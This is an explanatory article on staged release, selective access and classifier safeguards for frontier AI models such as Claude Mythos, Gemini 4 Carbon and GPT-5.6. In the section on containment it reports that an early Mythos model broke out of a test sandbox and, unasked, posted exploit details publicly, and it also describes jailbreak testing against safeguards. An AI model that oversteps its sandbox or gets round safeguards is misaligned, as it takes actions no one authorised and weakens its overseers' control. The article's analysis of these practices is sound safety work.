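# Staged Release and Voluntary Pre-Release Review of Frontier AI Models as Containment

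## What is being contained, and the argument for restricting release

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model up to then, but did not put it on general sale. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document published with the announcement, gives the model's skill at cybersecurity as the main reason. Anthropic gave access to about fifty organisations that build or maintain important software, on terms that limited them to security work.

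This was a case of staged release, in which a developer widens access to a model in planned steps and can stop between them. AI companies combine it with two related practices. They sell the public a version with some capabilities blocked and offer approved users a less restricted one. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of the Mythos Preview programme, reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI do this for high-risk security work. AI companies also let government bodies test a model before launch. Much of this is voluntary, at least in form.

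In one well-known precedent, OpenAI held back GPT-2, an early text generator, in 2019 because it did not know what people would do with cheap machine-written text. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi contrasts that general precaution with a much more specific fear in 2026, that anyone with a credit card could have obtained unknown flaws in nearly all the world's software. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic went beyond holding back a single model and paused the general release of all new advanced models.

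### What a lab can take back after launch

A frontier model is one at or near the limit of what AI can do when it appears. Mythos Preview is a large language model that produces text, including computer code, and can also work as an agent, running programs and using tools over many steps with little supervision. Such a model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so a decision about release is largely a decision about who holds that file.

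Under hosted access, the weights stay on servers that the developer or a cloud company runs, and customers send requests and get answers back. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that the developer can still update its safety filters, revoke a customer's access, monitor how people use the model, or shut the service down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 experts, adds that a host can roll out a fix to every user at once.

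Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and once someone does, the developer loses all of those powers. Users can copy the weights, retrain the model to remove its safety behaviour and share the result, and the developer may never find out. Access ranges from purely internal use to the publication of everything, including the training data, but Zhang treats publishing the weights as the important dividing line because nobody can reverse it. Staged restriction therefore makes sense only for hosted models, or before a developer publishes the weights.

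Hosted access can also have effects that a lab cannot reverse. After the lab closes an account, the customer keeps any working attack code they obtained, and a competitor that saved enough of the model's answers can still train another model on them.

### Why hacking skill serves both sides

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is working code that uses it. Turning a flaw into a reliable attack used to take rare expertise, which gave defenders some protection. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, by Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), names Mythos Preview's ability to turn vulnerabilities into exploits as a primary reason for its restricted launch. The team tested the model on a benchmark of 41 known and already repaired flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. Mythos Preview managed to run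 code of its own choosing on 21 of them. No other model did so on any of the flaws when run in the same way, although one succeeded on two with its own specialised software around it.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, also calls the model a step up in a field that was already moving fast. One of the institute's tests simulates a 32-step attack on a computer network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* reports that Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Anthropic's previous best model. Nobody was defending the test networks, so the result is better evidence of the risk to weakly protected companies than to well-guarded ones.

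The same skill is also valuable to attackers, which is what "dual use" means. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's public announcement, describes a flaw that the model found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for unusually good security. The flaw was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Anthropic told the maintainers, who fixed it. If a criminal had run the same search first, they would have had a way to attack those machines.

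Separating offensive and defensive uses inside the model is hard. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* programme page attributes the cyber skill to general programming ability, because a model that can understand and modify complex software can also find its weak points. A lab that makes a model better at programming will probably make it better at hacking too, even if it doesn't intend to. Defenders can also use attack skill themselves, for instance to learn which of a thousand reported bugs an intruder could exploit. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) takes this furthest, and proposes building strong attacking agents in sealed environments and using them to train purely defensive agents that are safe to release.

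A lab can sort requests by how often they are innocent and how much harm they could do. Anthropic's system card uses three classes. Writing a computer worm is prohibited, since almost nobody has a good reason to ask for one. Exploit development is high-risk dual use, because it has some honest uses but could do a lot of harm. Looking for vulnerabilities is ordinary dual use, because most people who do it are trying to protect systems. A security professional's routine work can fall into more than one of these classes.

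The usual argument for holding back a model that helps both attackers and defenders is that defenders have more to do. An attacker has to find a flaw, write an exploit and use it, while a defender has to find the same flaw, write, test and ship a repair, and then wait for users to install it. Security researchers have long compensated for this through responsible disclosure, in which they tell the software's maker about a flaw first and the public later, commonly after 90 days. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Oracle's Gambit* that AI undermines this arrangement, because anyone with the same model can easily rediscover the flaw during those 90 days. Defenders can still get a head start by having a better model than the attacker, and the AI company decides who gets that model.

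They model this as a game. The company first chooses how long defenders will have the model to themselves. Defender and attacker then race over a set of flaws, each at a speed that depends on the model available to them. The defender's losses depend on the gap between the two sides' capabilities and barely fall when both improve together. Releasing the model to everyone immediately or withholding it from everyone opens no gap, so the best policy in the game is to give defenders early access for a limited period. This result depends on the game's assumption that the attacker has a shorter path, and on capability values that a panel of language models estimated, so the game is more a clear statement of the logic than a measurement. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) had earlier named the general policy "differential access", which means shaping who can use a capable system so that defenders come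 out ahead.

### Three meanings of containment

Containment covers several aims that need different tools. A lab may want to stop outsiders from misusing its model, as when a criminal asks for an exploit. It may want to stop rivals or hostile states from copying the model, either by stealing the weights or by distillation, training a new model on the old one's answers. Or it may want to stop the model itself from taking harmful actions that nobody requested. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, also separates misuse from loss of control. He links misuse to the safeguards around a model and how well developers test them, and loss of control to how carefully developers train the model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*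 (2026) likewise lists the spread of open weights and the loss of control as separate problems with separate research programmes.

A practice can serve one of these aims and do nothing for another. Safety classifiers, which are separate AI systems that watch requests and block dangerous ones, work against misuse by customers but not against theft, because a thief runs the stolen weights on other machines without the classifiers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of such a theft up to December 2025, but it cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

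Guarding a model's weights does not control what the model does. During testing, Anthropic put an early version of Mythos Preview in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer with access to only a few online services, and a simulated user told it to break out and send the researcher a message. It broke out, gained wide access to the internet and sent the message. Then, without being asked, it posted details of its exploit on several obscure public websites. Anthropic says the incident was not a full escape from containment because the weights were on a separate system throughout and the model showed no ability to reach them.

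Conversely, a review can concern control alone. Before letting staff use an early version widely, Anthropic for the first time spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage the company's own systems. A model could pass that check and still write an exploit for a criminal who asked for one.

Keeping a model off general sale mostly helps prevent misuse. It also makes distillation harder, since fewer people see the model's answers. It does very little for control, because the developer's own staff still use the model. Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally on 24 February, six weeks before the public heard of it, and Anthropic's risk report on the model describes heavy internal use for programming and generating data. Denying outsiders access does not affect the danger that report examines, which is that a model could tamper with its own organisation, for example by altering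 the results of safety research.

### The argument in six premises

The argument that Anthropic and others make for restricting release depends on more steps than its defenders usually state. The full argument is roughly as follows.

1. The developer recognises the dangerous capability before releasing the model.
2. The restrictions keep that capability from the people who would misuse it.
3. Nobody else offers an equivalent capability while the restrictions last.
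4. Defenders and others use the time gained to reduce the harm that wider access would do later.
5. The model does no serious harm before release, while the developer and its testers are already using it.
6. Developers keep restricting their models when doing so costs them money or a competitive lead.

If all six hold, then restricted release leads to less expected harm than the immediate general release of the same model.

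Unless a developer recognizes the danger early, it has no reason to restrict release. A lab can influence whether outsiders get access to its model, but not whether a substitute appears. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) lists the ways around a restriction: theft, leaks, distillation, access through intermediaries, independent development, and the release of a comparable model by a foreign or domestic competitor. Anthropic never expected the delay to be long. Cheng and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that they expected models of this level to be widely available within six to twelve months. How the time is used therefore matters, since a delay in which nobody repairs anything only postpones the damage.

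Commey condenses the timing into one inequality:

T_P < min(T_S, τ)

Here T_P is the time at which the chosen defenders have their protection in place, T_S the time at which a capable adversary obtains a substitute, and τ the date of public release. The head start succeeds only if the protection is in place before both the substitute and the release arrive. Suppose that protection and substitute each arrive at random, with a constant chance per month. If defenders need six months on average, adversaries need a year, and the lab releases the model after six months, the defenders finish first about 52 per cent of the time. If the lab waits a full year, the figure rises to about 63 per cent. It cannot pass 67 per cent however long the lab waits, because in a third of cases the substitute arrives before the protection does. Past a certain point, only faster protection or slower adversaries help.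 The numbers are invented, but a ceiling of this kind is a general feature of the set-up.

The last two premises extend the argument to the months before release and to the next model. The premise about the next model matters more than it might seem to, because Anthropic chose to withhold Mythos Preview when its own rules did not require it to. According to a footnote in the system card, the decision did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's written framework for handling catastrophic risks.

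The conclusion is deliberately limited to comparing the expected harm of restricted release with that of immediate general release. It does not compare either with never building the model. Because the comparison is of expected harm, a restriction may be worth having even if some attackers get around it. If a premise is only partly true, the conclusion is weaker, but perhaps only slightly.

The conclusion also leaves out some of the harms of restriction. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026), an independent developer outside the programme, remarked that calling a model too dangerous to release is good publicity, but still accepted the restriction as a reasonable trade-off for giving trusted teams more time. Others outside have more to lose. *Asymmetry by Design* warns that organisations without access grow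 more exposed if attackers obtain similar tools anyway. According to Commey, this happens when a state agency can steal or distil a substitute faster than a small software project can find one, because the restriction then delays the agency less than the project.

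## Staged release: widening access in steps

A staged release can start with a small group of users or with a weak version of the model. Either counts as staged only if the developer intends to widen access and can change the next step based on what it learns in the interval. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) defines the practice slightly differently, as release in stages over a predetermined period. The time between stages is for work that lowers risk, such as watching for malicious users or studying possible harms.

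Staged release differs from a plain delay, in which nobody outside the company has the model until launch day, when everyone gets it. During a delay, the company can keep testing but learns nothing from outside use. A commercial beta gives outsiders early access, usually so that the company can find bugs or ration scarce computing power, and the company intends to launch unless the product fails. Permanent withholding includes no plan to widen access. Research access lets outsiders study a model, often on terms that rule out commercial use, and need not lead to wider access.

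One arrangement can fit several of these descriptions, and a company's motives are a poor guide to which one applies. OpenAI offered GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, only to approved users and only through its own servers. According to *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022), it did so partly for commercial reasons and partly because it feared mass-produced disinformation. A better test is whether serious misuse by the first group of users would delay access for the second. If it would, the release is staged, whatever else the company gains from it.

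### From fully closed to fully open

Solaiman arranged the publicly known generative AI systems of 2018 to 2022 along a gradient with six levels of access:

- Fully closed: only the developer, or a few people inside it, can use the system. Google's image generator Imagen is an example.
- Gradual or staged: the developer widens access over time.
- Hosted: people use the model on the developer's servers through a simple interface, as with the image generator Midjourney.
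- Cloud or API access: customers' own programs send requests to the model, which allows more thorough testing and sometimes further training.
- Downloadable: outsiders can copy the weights, though the developer keeps back other parts, such as the training data.
- Fully open: anyone can download everything, as with GPT-J, a language model from the research collective EleutherAI.

The other levels in this list are positions on the gradient, while staged access is a way of moving along it. Developers decide separately whether to admit everyone or only approved people. For example, they can open a hosted model to the public or offer a download only to vetted researchers. Solaiman considers vetting unreliable for downloads, because researchers share files within their circles and the developer cannot monitor this, but thinks it still creates some barrier.

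Widening access lets more outsiders check a system for faults but makes misuse harder to control. Restricting access concentrates power in the few companies that can build such systems. Solaiman found that developers restricted language models more often after GPT-2, and that the most powerful models, especially those from large companies, tended to be closed. Caution may explain some of this, but large companies are also the ones able to build powerful models and withhold them.

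Shevlane's theory of structured access covers the hosted part of the gradient. Under structured access, the developer lets people use a model without giving them enough information to rebuild or alter it. This requires two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what, either through the software itself or through procedures such as vetting customers. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from removing the use controls or building a copy without them, because vetting achieves little if an approved user can pass the model file on.

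Shevlane argues for hosting a model over selective publication because disclosing only part of the "how-to" knowledge cannot limit people to good uses. Researchers at Microsoft once worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive text, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce any text. Users could do nothing with the chatbot without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use it for any purpose. The developer of a hosted model can instead refuse particular requests.

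Structured access refers to the controls at a given moment, and staging refers to how the developer loosens them over time. A developer can use either without the other, as OpenAI did with GPT-2.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. It had trained four versions with different numbers of parameters, the adjustable values that make up a model's weights. Larger versions tended to write more coherent text, and OpenAI worried that people would use them for fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. It therefore published the smallest version first. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019), OpenAI's own report on the process, describes the steps.

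| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published with the model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The first announcement |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four versions, to help people and software recognise machine-written text and to study bias |
| August | 774 million | The first version of the report |
| November | 1.5 billion | The updated report |

Between releases, OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation, and talked to security experts and to policymakers in defence and intelligence. It also arranged research access for four outside institutions, which received the model under a non-commercial agreement, a secure interface for generating text with the larger versions, or both. Cornell University studied how easily machine-written disinformation deceives people, and a centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute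 studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could still detect GPT-2's text after someone had retrained the model on a specialised subject.

The monitoring found discussion of misuse on public forums but no direct misuse. The people discussing it showed little technical understanding. The discussion had declined by mid-May, and OpenAI took this to mean that press coverage had prompted it. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that watching forums can reveal amateurs and moderately skilled people, but not state-sponsored groups, which do not plan in public. The team knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

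Meanwhile, a student at the Technical University of Munich replicated GPT-2 and planned to publish his version, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. A group at Brown University did publish a similar model, partly to show that replication was feasible. OpenAI concluded that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy, because it had already described GPT-2 and released a small version, which was enough for a motivated group to reproduce the full model.

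When it released the largest version, OpenAI attributed its confidence to minimal evidence of misuse, useful applications such as grammar correction and code completion, and what it had learned from its partners. It also hoped that the nine months had given the public time to become more sceptical of what they read. The evidence does not show that the staging prevented any harm, since observers would have seen little misuse either if the caution had worked or if the model had never been very dangerous. The fact that little happened even with a similar model in circulation perhaps favours the second explanation. The staging did give OpenAI information it would not otherwise have had before the final release.

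### Project Glasswing

Each stage of GPT-2's release made a stronger version available to everybody. When Anthropic offered Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing in April 2026, it controlled who was in the first group and gave that group the strongest model at once.

Anthropic named eleven launch partners. Three of them, Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services, run large cloud services, and two, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, sell security products. The others were Apple, the chip and network companies Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom, the bank JPMorganChase, and the non-profit Linux Foundation. The group also included more than 40 other organisations, and Anthropic published no criteria for choosing these beyond their work on critical software. Maintainers of open-source software, who are often volunteers, could apply through a separate programme. Many of the partners had already been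 using the model for several weeks when the public first heard of it, so the first stage began before the announcement.

The members included Google, which develops the competing Gemini models, so Anthropic's containment was not meant to keep Mythos Preview away from every rival. Willison regretted OpenAI's absence from the list, because its GPT-5.4 already had a strong reputation for finding vulnerabilities and stronger OpenAI models were close.

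Partners were to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic expected them to search code for flaws, test finished programs without seeing the source code, secure the devices on their networks, and carry out penetration testing, in which a security team attacks a system with its owner's permission. Penetration testing takes much the same skill as a real attack, so the limits on use depend heavily on partners being honest and on someone checking how they use the model. Anthropic could monitor partners' use because the model is hosted, but its announcement did not explain how it would do so.

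Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, an average of just under $2 million per organisation in the programme. Once the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text, such as part of a word). They could reach the model through Anthropic or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source organisations, with $2.5 million going through the Linux Foundation to two security projects and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

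Anthropic had no plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It wanted customers eventually to be able to use models of the same class, once it had safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to try new safeguards first on a forthcoming Opus model that posed less risk. The head-start argument for restriction implies a somewhat different condition, that access should widen when defenders have fixed enough vulnerabilities. Anthropic set no target for fixes. It promised to report within 90 days on what it had learned and which vulnerabilities partners had fixed, but it did not make wider access depend on the report.

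The next step came on 9 June 2026, nine weeks after the announcement and four weeks before that reporting deadline, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. KIberblick's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026), an article on a German news site for IT professionals, reports that Anthropic made its Mythos model with loosened restrictions available only to Glasswing partners.

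On 6 October Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, through which security professionals can apply for models with fewer blocks, into three tiers. It moved the existing Glasswing members into one called Specialized Access. Every tier covers the company's most capable models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, and new ones as they appear. The change turned an arrangement for one model and a list of chosen organisations into a permanent system to which professionals apply. The public's access has widened since April, but nothing in the new scheme indicates a final stage at which everyone receives the same model with the same restrictions.

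Anthropic decides who enters each grade, and critics objected to developers having that control long before Glasswing. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommends outside audits during a staged release, with a neutral third party, which it calls a "staged release board", choosing who gets early access. If the developer chooses, auditors may fear losing access for publishing unflattering results. A board could also bring in a wider range of users and so reveal more of the ways people will use a model. Shevlane likewise holds that structured access does not require companies to make these decisions, since they could hand them to other bodies or governments could regulate them. Anthropic itself suggested in April that an independent body might be ideal for running large cybersecurity projects of this kind in the medium term.

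### Google's Gemini 4 Carbon

Google had moved towards the same practice in July 2026, when it restricted Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a specialised security model, to governments and trusted partners. It published neither selection criteria nor a general release date, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026). In September it set up a standing channel for early access, which Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* describes as a way to bring its AI to a trusted group of cloud customers, government agencies and security partners.

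The terms of this channel are more explicit than those in Anthropic's announcement. Under the terms in Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, Google runs background checks on applicants' security history and record of ethical operations. A partner may give the security model only to its own cybersecurity, incident-response or penetration-testing teams, must track how employees use it, and may not share or resell access. Permitted tasks include authorised simulated attacks, malware analysis and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions from its finished form). KIberblick reports that Google counts more than 650 partners and offers them an option under which it retains none of their data. If Google later suspects misuse by a partner that chose this option, it may have to rely largely on the partner's own records.

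On 28 October 2026 Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, announced a new general-purpose model in *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). He called it the company's strongest, with leading cybersecurity skills. At first, only selected cyber defenders could use it. Google planned to admit more through Fairwind and then open the model to developers, businesses and consumers "as soon as possible".

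Google gave safety as its reason for releasing Carbon in stages. *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026) quotes the company as wanting to gather feedback and "iterat[e] on guardrails", meaning the safeguards around the model. KIberblick likewise reports that Google described the rollout as deliberately cautious, said it was taking part in the US government's voluntary testing of new models, and wanted to adjust the protections before wider release. Neither account mentions a shortage of computing power, but there could still have been one, since a company has little reason to advertise it. Google's published test results do fit its stated reason. When the company tested Carbon's hacking skills without the safeguards intended for the product, the model scored 88.2 per cent on a test of finding real vulnerabilities.

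Carbon's restricted stage lasted 13 days. Google opened the model to developers, enterprises, scientists and consumers on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). Its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon, also had a 13-day restricted stage. Franzen dates its introduction to approved security partners to 30 September and its wider launch to 13 October. The identical intervals could mean that adjusting safeguards takes Google about two weeks, or that Google routinely gives defenders access first and releases the model to everyone else on a set schedule.

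Thirteen days is short by earlier standards. OpenAI staged GPT-2's release over nine months, and Solaiman wrote that substantial research on a system's effects on society generally takes weeks or months, sometimes years. But the public dates can understate how early access began. KIberblick reports that the security company Wiz used Argon to find a set of flaws on 19 August, 55 days before the model's general release.

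### Where the definition is hard to apply

Writers disagree about whether a model counts as released when only approved organisations have it. Willison wrote that Anthropic "didn't release" Mythos but made it available to a restricted set of partners. Constantin (2026) wrote in *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* that Google "has released" Carbon to a small group of defenders, although the two arrangements were much alike. Anthropic itself described Mythos Preview both ways, calling it "unreleased" in the announcement but offering it on its programme page as a "gated research preview", with prices and a choice of sellers.

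Both descriptions are defensible, because "release" can mean general availability or any use outside the developer. Mythos Preview was not generally available, but more than fifty outside organisations, some of them very large, used it regularly. Somebody with a stolen password could get in through any employee account that has access to such a model, and Solaiman counts shared screens and shared login details among the leaks that a developer cannot fully monitor. Judging the risk of misuse requires knowing who has access and under what controls. The choice of word matters most in rules. If a law or company policy requires a check "before release" but does not define the term, a developer could serve dozens of corporations for months without triggering the check.

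It is also unclear whether a release on a fixed timetable counts as staged. Suppose a company gives a model to banks on the first day of a month and to the public on the last, and will not change those dates whatever it learns. Solaiman's definition seems to include this case, because it refers to a predetermined period. But if staged release requires a real chance to stop, the company has only spread out its launch. The banks still benefit, since they have a month to repair their systems. In the game that Landolt and colleagues describe, defenders also gain from a period of early access whose length the company fixes at the outset. However, a fixed timetable offers no protection against a danger discovered in the second week, because the company will release the model to the public anyway.

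The real cases fall between a fixed timetable and a firm rule. OpenAI wrote that examples of misuse would affect the timing of its decisions on GPT-2. Anthropic named better safeguards as its condition but did not say how good they had to be, and neither Franzen nor KIberblick reports any test that Carbon's safeguards had to pass. All three companies kept the power to stop, which is enough to call these releases staged. Outsiders cannot tell from a release that went ahead whether the company would ever have stopped it. They could judge better if the company had published beforehand what finding would make it stop.

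A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall that version, but it can still withhold others. After OpenAI released the small GPT-2 in February 2019, it could still have withheld the three larger versions, so staging served a purpose as long as a stronger version remained unreleased. A developer that releases a single model to wider audiences in stages has no stronger version to withhold if the weights become public. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers and planned to publish the weights later. Somebody leaked them 12 days after the hosted launch, which made the remaining stages pointless.

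## One model with two sets of safeguards

A developer that hosts its model can also give different customers different safeguards. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched one model under two names: Claude Fable 5, which went on general sale with strong safeguards against misuse, and Claude Mythos 5, which went to the Project Glasswing partners with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Both cost $10 for a million input tokens and $50 for a million output tokens, 40 per cent of the price of Mythos Preview.

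This is selective exposure, in which a developer blocks some capabilities for the public and unblocks them for approved users. With GPT-2, by contrast, OpenAI first released a weaker model than the one it held back. Fable 5 has all of Mythos 5's ability, so the blocking software and the vetting of approved users have to keep the dangerous part from attackers. The second premise of the argument for restriction, that restrictions keep a dangerous capability from people who would misuse it, therefore depends on how well both work.

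A developer can also lift safeguards by subject. Anthropic planned a programme that would give biologists Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with its cybersecurity safeguards.

### From request to answer

Suppose a programmer asks Fable 5 to search a company's payment software for security flaws and then write an exploit for the worst one. Safety classifiers check both the request and Fable 5's output for content about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, Fable 5 also gives degraded answers to prompts about building cutting-edge AI.

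For cybersecurity, Anthropic trains the classifiers to distinguish four categories. Three match the classes in its system card for Mythos Preview, and the fourth covers work with almost no potential for abuse. In July 2026 the company published how it intended Fable 5 to handle each category.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, moving stolen data | Block |
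| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large share |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, investigating a break-in | Allow, apart from errors |

The programmer's exploit clearly belongs in the high-risk category. The search is harder to place because its category depends on how difficult the flaws are, which nobody knows before looking.

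Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, writes that Anthropic can allow, monitor or block a request. If the classifiers allow it, Fable 5 answers as Mythos 5 would. If they block it, the system passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model at the time, and tells the user. For monitoring, Anthropic keeps all traffic to these models for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests, and it promises not to train new models on the data.

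The handover gives honest users a better experience than a refusal. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic considers it safe because Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. The handover therefore withholds only the abilities that Fable 5 has and Opus 4.8 lacks. A criminal whose plan requires only the older model's abilities may still get help from it if they can get past its own safeguards.

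Before launch, Anthropic and several outside groups looked for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. Above all, they looked for a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of request. When nobody tried to evade the classifiers, Fable 5 made no progress on a set of hacking tasks. Anthropic then ran an automated attacker that could take 400 turns and backtrack whenever the classifiers blocked it. SC Media reports that this attacker succeeded 5.4 per cent of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6 per cent against Opus 4.8. The tasks were mostly simple, and some only required encrypting files on a remote server, so the results are better for comparing the two models than for estimating the risk of a real attack.

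Outside testers' results were also good, with one exception. One partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about planning attacks, developing exploits and evading defences, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. The model complied with none of them. A public contest with cash rewards drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours and produced two jailbreaks for particular tasks but no universal one. The exception was Britain's AI Security Institute, which made progress towards a universal jailbreak in what Anthropic calls a brief initial testing window.

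### What the safety margin costs

No classifier separates harmful from harmless requests perfectly, so developers have to choose which mistakes to accept. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this group of requests the safety margin. A wider margin catches more attacks that look like ordinary work. It also protects against jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that shifts the classifier's boundary slightly gives access only to requests inside the margin, which are unlikely to be dangerous. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much wider than for any earlier model.

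Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average. The Hacker News (2026) points out that this figure includes justified handovers. It is therefore an upper limit on the disruption to honest users, not the classifiers' error rate. Still, most of the people affected are probably honest. If 100 of every 100,000 sessions were malicious, and the classifiers caught all of them while sending 5 per cent of all sessions to the older model, 4,900 of the 5,000 handovers would affect people who meant no harm. The malicious share in this example is invented, but the result is similar whenever attackers are rare.

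An average also obscures how unevenly handovers affect users. Somebody drafting a report may never see one, while a penetration tester could see them for most of the working day. Biologists were affected most. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. It explains that harmful and useful biology often involve the same steps. To make a live vaccine, for instance, scientists must grow the pathogen that the vaccine protects against. Building a more precise classifier first would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months, so Anthropic started with a broad one and refined it later.

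The refinement took about two months. Anthropic rewrote the rules on which biology content is allowed, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier. It released the update on 7 August. In the company's tests, the update cut biology-related handovers by about 85 per cent. It mainly helped people asking about symptoms, laboratory results or schoolwork. Requests involving virology, toxicology or molecular design still went to an Opus model, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional drug development.

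A similar change for cybersecurity came in September with the next version. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, users of its coding tool should see around 60 per cent fewer interventions per session. Part of that fall comes from a change of policy rather than better classifiers, because Fable 5.1 is now allowed to search source code for vulnerabilities. Penetration testing, writing exploits and scanning finished programs without their source code still trigger a handover. Anthropic also kept a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 than for its Opus 5 model, whose safeguards trigger less often.

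### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on 9 July 2026, in three sizes called Sol, Terra and Luna, with Sol the most capable. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) states that no single safeguard can stop determined misuse, and describes several that work at different times. Anthropic also layers its safeguards, including training its models to decline dangerous requests, but OpenAI has published more about how its layers work together.

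In the first layer, OpenAI trains the model to refuse prohibited requests, even when users disguise their purpose. The second layer operates while the model is writing. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a new kind of classifier for Sol and Terra that checks the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) for patterns that tend to come before harmful text. When it finds one, the system pauses the answer while a separate reasoning model examines the content, then either blocks the answer or lets it continue. A fast classifier also scans every conversation for sensitive subjects and passes anything relevant to the same reasoning model.

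OpenAI's third layer is account review. A request that looks innocent on its own may be one of fifty attempts to link exploits together, which only a review of the whole account would reveal. Depending on the findings, OpenAI can apply stricter blocking, ask the user to apply for trusted access, or close the account. In the last layer, trusted access, OpenAI reserves the most sensitive capabilities for users it has checked.

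OpenAI estimates that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on its earlier models. As a result, honest users face refusals and delays, as they do with Fable 5. In ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, OpenAI gives them a button to retry a blocked request on a less capable model, whereas Anthropic's system switches models automatically.

The system card also reports that, on a deliberately difficult set of test cases, the monitoring caught 94.8 per cent of the high-risk biology content but only 80.6 per cent of the high-risk cybersecurity content. OpenAI argues that these cybersecurity misses would be hard to exploit, because real hacking takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges and an attacker who needs a new trick for each one will soon find the effort prohibitive. If the misses were independent, five harmful steps in a row would all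 get through about three times in ten thousand.

The steps are not independent if the attacker has a universal jailbreak, because the same jailbreak then works at every step. OpenAI therefore concentrated its testing on universal jailbreaks. It spent more than 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours on automated attacks, or about 80 years of work for one Nvidia A100 chip. Some jailbreaks get past the safeguards but degrade the model's answers too much to be useful, so the team also measured how well the model worked under the best attack it found. With blocking switched off, Sol solved 83.0 per cent of a set of security tasks under this attack, against 83.6 per cent normally, so the attack barely reduced its ability. With the safeguards on, the attack at first succeeded on 10 per cent of tasks, and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. This last result covers only that attack, which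 OpenAI's engineers had already studied.

### Vetting the approved users

OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) justifies the programme with the example request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which any classifier could not easily judge because it could come from the code's maintainer or from a thief who had copied the code. OpenAI therefore considers who is making the request.

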